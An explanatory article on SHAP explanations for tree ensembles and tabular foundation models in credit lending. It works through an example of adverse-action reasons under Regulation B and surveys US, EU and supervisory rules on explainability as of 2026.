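Banks and insurers make many of their decisions with models trained on tabular data, and tree ensembles have long been among the best models for such data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 datasets and found that the ensembles usually predicted better on tables of around 10,000 rows. TreeSHAP explains these models with little computation, and XGBoost and LightGBM have it built in. XGBoost users can get SHAP values by adding `pred_contribs=True` to the prediction call.

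Wettenstein and colleagues list applications in finance, medicine, ecology, disaster prediction and law enforcement. The 34,000 citations that SHAP's defenders point to mainly measure interest among researchers. A 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority gives a better idea of business use. Among firms that used AI, 81% used some method to explain it. Feature importance was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. The survey did not test whether the firms interpreted their results correctly.

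### Tabular foundation models

TreeSHAP is useful only as long as people use tree ensembles, which now have a serious rival in TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. TabPFN takes a training table and the rows to predict, and returns predictions without updating its weights. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues report in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that it outperformed tuned tree ensembles on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

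TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models, so users of TabPFN, a neural network, have to use general-purpose estimators such as KernelSHAP. These need many predictions for each explanation, and each prediction takes much more compute than it would with a tree ensemble, because the network has to relate the new row to the training table.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024), Rundel and colleagues instead suggest removing a feature by deleting its column from the table and predicting again, which is practical because TabPFN needs no fitting. This is Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 method without the retraining, although larger problems still need sampling. Deleting columns also changes what the attributions measure, because a coalition's value is now what TabPFN would predict from a table with only those columns. A column that the full model ignores can therefore still get credit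 for being informative.

A third option is to train a tree ensemble to imitate the network and apply TreeSHAP to the imitation. Wettenstein and colleagues cite several recent papers that explain complex models this way. The values are exact for the imitation, but not necessarily for the original. If TabPFN predicts a default risk of 40% and the trees predict 30%, the explanation accounts for the wrong prediction. Even when the two predictions agree, the trees may rely on one of two correlated columns while TabPFN relies on the other.

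### From SHAP values to reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Under the text quoted on BankersOnline, a lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

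Suppose a lender's model adds up the separate effects of seven features to predict the log-odds of default. The lender refuses anyone with log-odds above −1.8, which is a default probability of about 14%. One applicant has log-odds of −0.4, a probability of about 40%. The table gives the applicant's marginal SHAP values in log-odds against two reference groups. The average log-odds are −3.0 for all applicants and −1.9 for those who only just qualified.

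| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Share of total card limit in use | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Share of limit in use on the fullest card | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Time in current job | 0.15 | 0.18 |
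| Total | 2.60 | 1.50 |

The lender writes the notice by ranking the features that raised the predicted risk and reporting the top four. A feature with a negative SHAP value lowered the predicted risk, so it cannot be a reason for refusal. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the reasons are missed payments, debt-to-income ratio, length of credit history and recent credit applications. The lender can list them roughly as worded here, because the CFPB does not require an explanation of how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

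### How the lender's choices change the reasons

When this applicant is compared with those who only just qualified, the four reasons are length of credit history, missed payments, recent credit applications and time in current job. Debt-to-income ratio is no longer among them because many people who just qualified also have high debts. The commentary allows either reference group for a credit-scoring system. A lender can find the factors where the applicant's score falls furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the pass mark. For an additive model, these shortfalls equal the marginal SHAP values in the table. Two lenders could therefore use the same model, follow the commentary and give the same applicant different reasons.

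A boosted-tree model has no separate score for each factor, so a lender cannot apply either method directly. The commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. SHAP values for the same reference group are a natural candidate, since they match the commentary's methods whenever the model is additive. But the commentary does not mention SHAP or explain how similar the results have to be when features interact.

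Under the commentary, reasons based on a credit-scoring system must relate only to factors that the system scored. This rules out reporting a feature that the model never uses, so a marginal value function is safer for SHAP than a conditional one.

A reason can be left off the list when its contribution is split among correlated features. Neither measure of card use appears in the first list, but together they add 0.55, more than any feature except missed payments. If the lender groups them, card use becomes the second reason and recent credit applications drops off the list. When the comparison is with applicants who just qualified, grouped card use adds 0.22 and replaces time in current job. Grouping seems closer to the purpose of the rule, which forbids lenders from omitting a principal reason. It also protects applicants from a lender that splits an awkward factor into several columns.

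Explaining the probability of default instead of the log-odds can also change the order in which features rank. For example, suppose another applicant has log-odds of 0 and is compared with three reference applicants. The first differs from the applicant only in having a lower debt ratio, which reduces the log-odds by 5. The other two differ only in having no missed payments, which reduces the log-odds by 2.

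| Output explained | Debt-to-income ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Probability of default | 16.4 points | 25.4 points |

In log-odds, the debt ratio is the leading reason because of one very large difference. That difference matters less in probabilities, since the risk is already close to zero at log-odds of −5. With a single reference applicant and an additive log-odds model, the order of the reasons would always be the same on both scales, because the feature that adds more to the log-odds would also add more to the probability, whichever other features were known.

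Addressing all four of the lender's reasons also may not be enough for approval. If the first applicant matched the average of those who barely qualified on all four reasons in that version of the notice, the log-odds would fall by 1.13, to −1.53. That is still above the limit of −1.8, so the lender would refuse the application again.

Some reasons come from outside the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, it has to disclose the bankruptcy, even if SHAP attributes more of the score to other features. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but fails a human review, the reasons must come from the review. Lenders that use an outside credit score must also disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept those factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

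### US rules in December 2026

The CFPB once gave more direct advice about complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders using them must be able to check their accuracy. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if that item did not reflect the real reason.

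The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it explained that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced compliance burdens. It was also cutting back enforcement, and argued that firms had no strong claim to rely on guidance that was never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

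Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the withdrawal of the circulars, because that duty comes from the law and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main changes: the bureau removed references to disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programs. None of these concerns the notice. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than another, so the amendment may weaken one reason for lenders to audit their models. Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that two organizations sued over the changes on 29 October.

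Banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check a model whose theoretical basis is hard to assess, but it does not name SHAP. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI.

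The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of the law. The guidance encourages banks to validate models they buy even when the vendor keeps the code secret. KernelSHAP can help here because it needs only the model's outputs.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, on 4 November. The title is the US government's current term for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework covers credit decisions but creates no new expectations for banks. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework fails to address models that reject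 creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Customers who see the data can spot errors that SHAP would miss. If a bank has recorded someone else's missed payment on an applicant's file, SHAP values will correctly show that missed payments raised the applicant's predicted risk, but only the applicant may know that the record is wrong.

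### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

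The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

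The court's suggestion describes a "what if" explanation, which SHAP provides only in special cases. In the additive credit model, replacing one feature's contribution with its reference average lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's SHAP value. This does not hold when features interact, as in the fever-and-cough tree. A lender could answer the court's question more directly by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model.

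Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect people and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. The Act as adopted in 2024 set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring, but did not propose a new date for Article 86. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act names SHAP or any other explanation method.

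### Advice to supervisors

In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues warn that existing explainability methods, including SHAP, can give unstable or misleading results. They suggest that regulators could accept models that are harder to explain but perform better, if banks have adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, those safeguards could include limits on where the bank may use them.

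Sheh (2026) gave US insurance regulators a more basic warning about SHAP in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a personal view presented in February 2026 to a book club run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Sheh classifies SHAP as "post-hoc rationalization", meaning that its explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour but is not meant to reproduce the model's reasoning. The explanation applies to one case and may no longer hold if the inputs change slightly.

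Sheh illustrates the unrealistic inputs behind marginal SHAP values mainly with a model that uses age and height. If most people in the data are adults, six-foot babies influence the explanation for a one-year-old more than two-foot babies do, even though the training data contains no six-foot babies. Sheh also states that the Shapley formula gives larger teams more weight, but in the slides' example of three people in a kayak, joining an empty kayak and joining both of the others each have a weight of 1/3.

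Sheh suggests asking whether one's opinion of a SHAP plot would change if it came from a simple regression or from a system that memorizes past cases. The two models could produce similar plots even though they would behave very differently on new applicants, so a regulator who receives only the plot has little basis for approving the model.

### How accurate SHAP-based reasons are

A lender can compute exact SHAP values for a tree ensemble and still not know whether the reported features would make much difference to the decision. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the US research organization FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford tested commercial and open-source tools on credit models, checking whether the features each tool identified drove the models' decisions. Some tools identified important features reliably, but the results varied, and no tool was best for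 every purpose. The study supports using tested explanation tools in lending, but not assuming that every SHAP implementation will give accurate reasons.

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. The methods can measure different things, so disagreement does not show which one is wrong. But a lender that tries several could choose the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. For a credit notice, a lender could fix and record the reference group, value function, feature groups and output scale before seeing any individual result.

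Accurate reasons can also leave discrimination undetected. Cickovic and Serafino mention the 2019 Apple Card controversy, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. Marginal SHAP gives no attribution to a feature the model doesn't use, even if other inputs carry the same information. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). SHAP can show that a model relies on rental history, but the lender has to compare outcomes between groups to find out whether this harms a particular group.

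### Using an interpretable model instead

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, rather than explaining complex ones. She points out that an explanation that always matched a complex model would make the model itself unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, particularly for tables whose columns have clear meanings.

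The argument about faithfulness needs some adjustment for SHAP. Exact SHAP values are correct average contributions, so they are not an inaccurate copy of the model. Their weakness is how much they omit, including how the prediction would respond to a change in income.

An additive model avoids several of these difficulties, because plots of each feature's effect describe the whole model and there are no interactions to divide among features. Unrealistic combinations such as six-foot babies cause no problems, because the model evaluates each feature separately. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who used a tool for additive models read its plots more accurately than those who used SHAP.

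But using an interpretable model does not determine which reasons a lender should give. The lender in the worked example used an additive model, and its four reasons still changed with the reference group and with how card use was grouped. Seeing the whole model makes these choices easier to inspect, but someone still has to make them. An additive model with hundreds of correlated columns may also be too large to understand in practice.

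The main reply to Rudin is that some complex models predict better, and that a less accurate model also harms people by leading lenders to refuse borrowers who would have repaid. A lender can test whether this applies to its own loans by training an additive model and a boosted-tree ensemble on the same past loans, then comparing their errors on later ones. If the trees do better, adding a few two-feature interactions to the additive model may close most of the gap. If a substantial gap remains, the lender can weigh the extra errors against the benefit of a model it can interpret directly.
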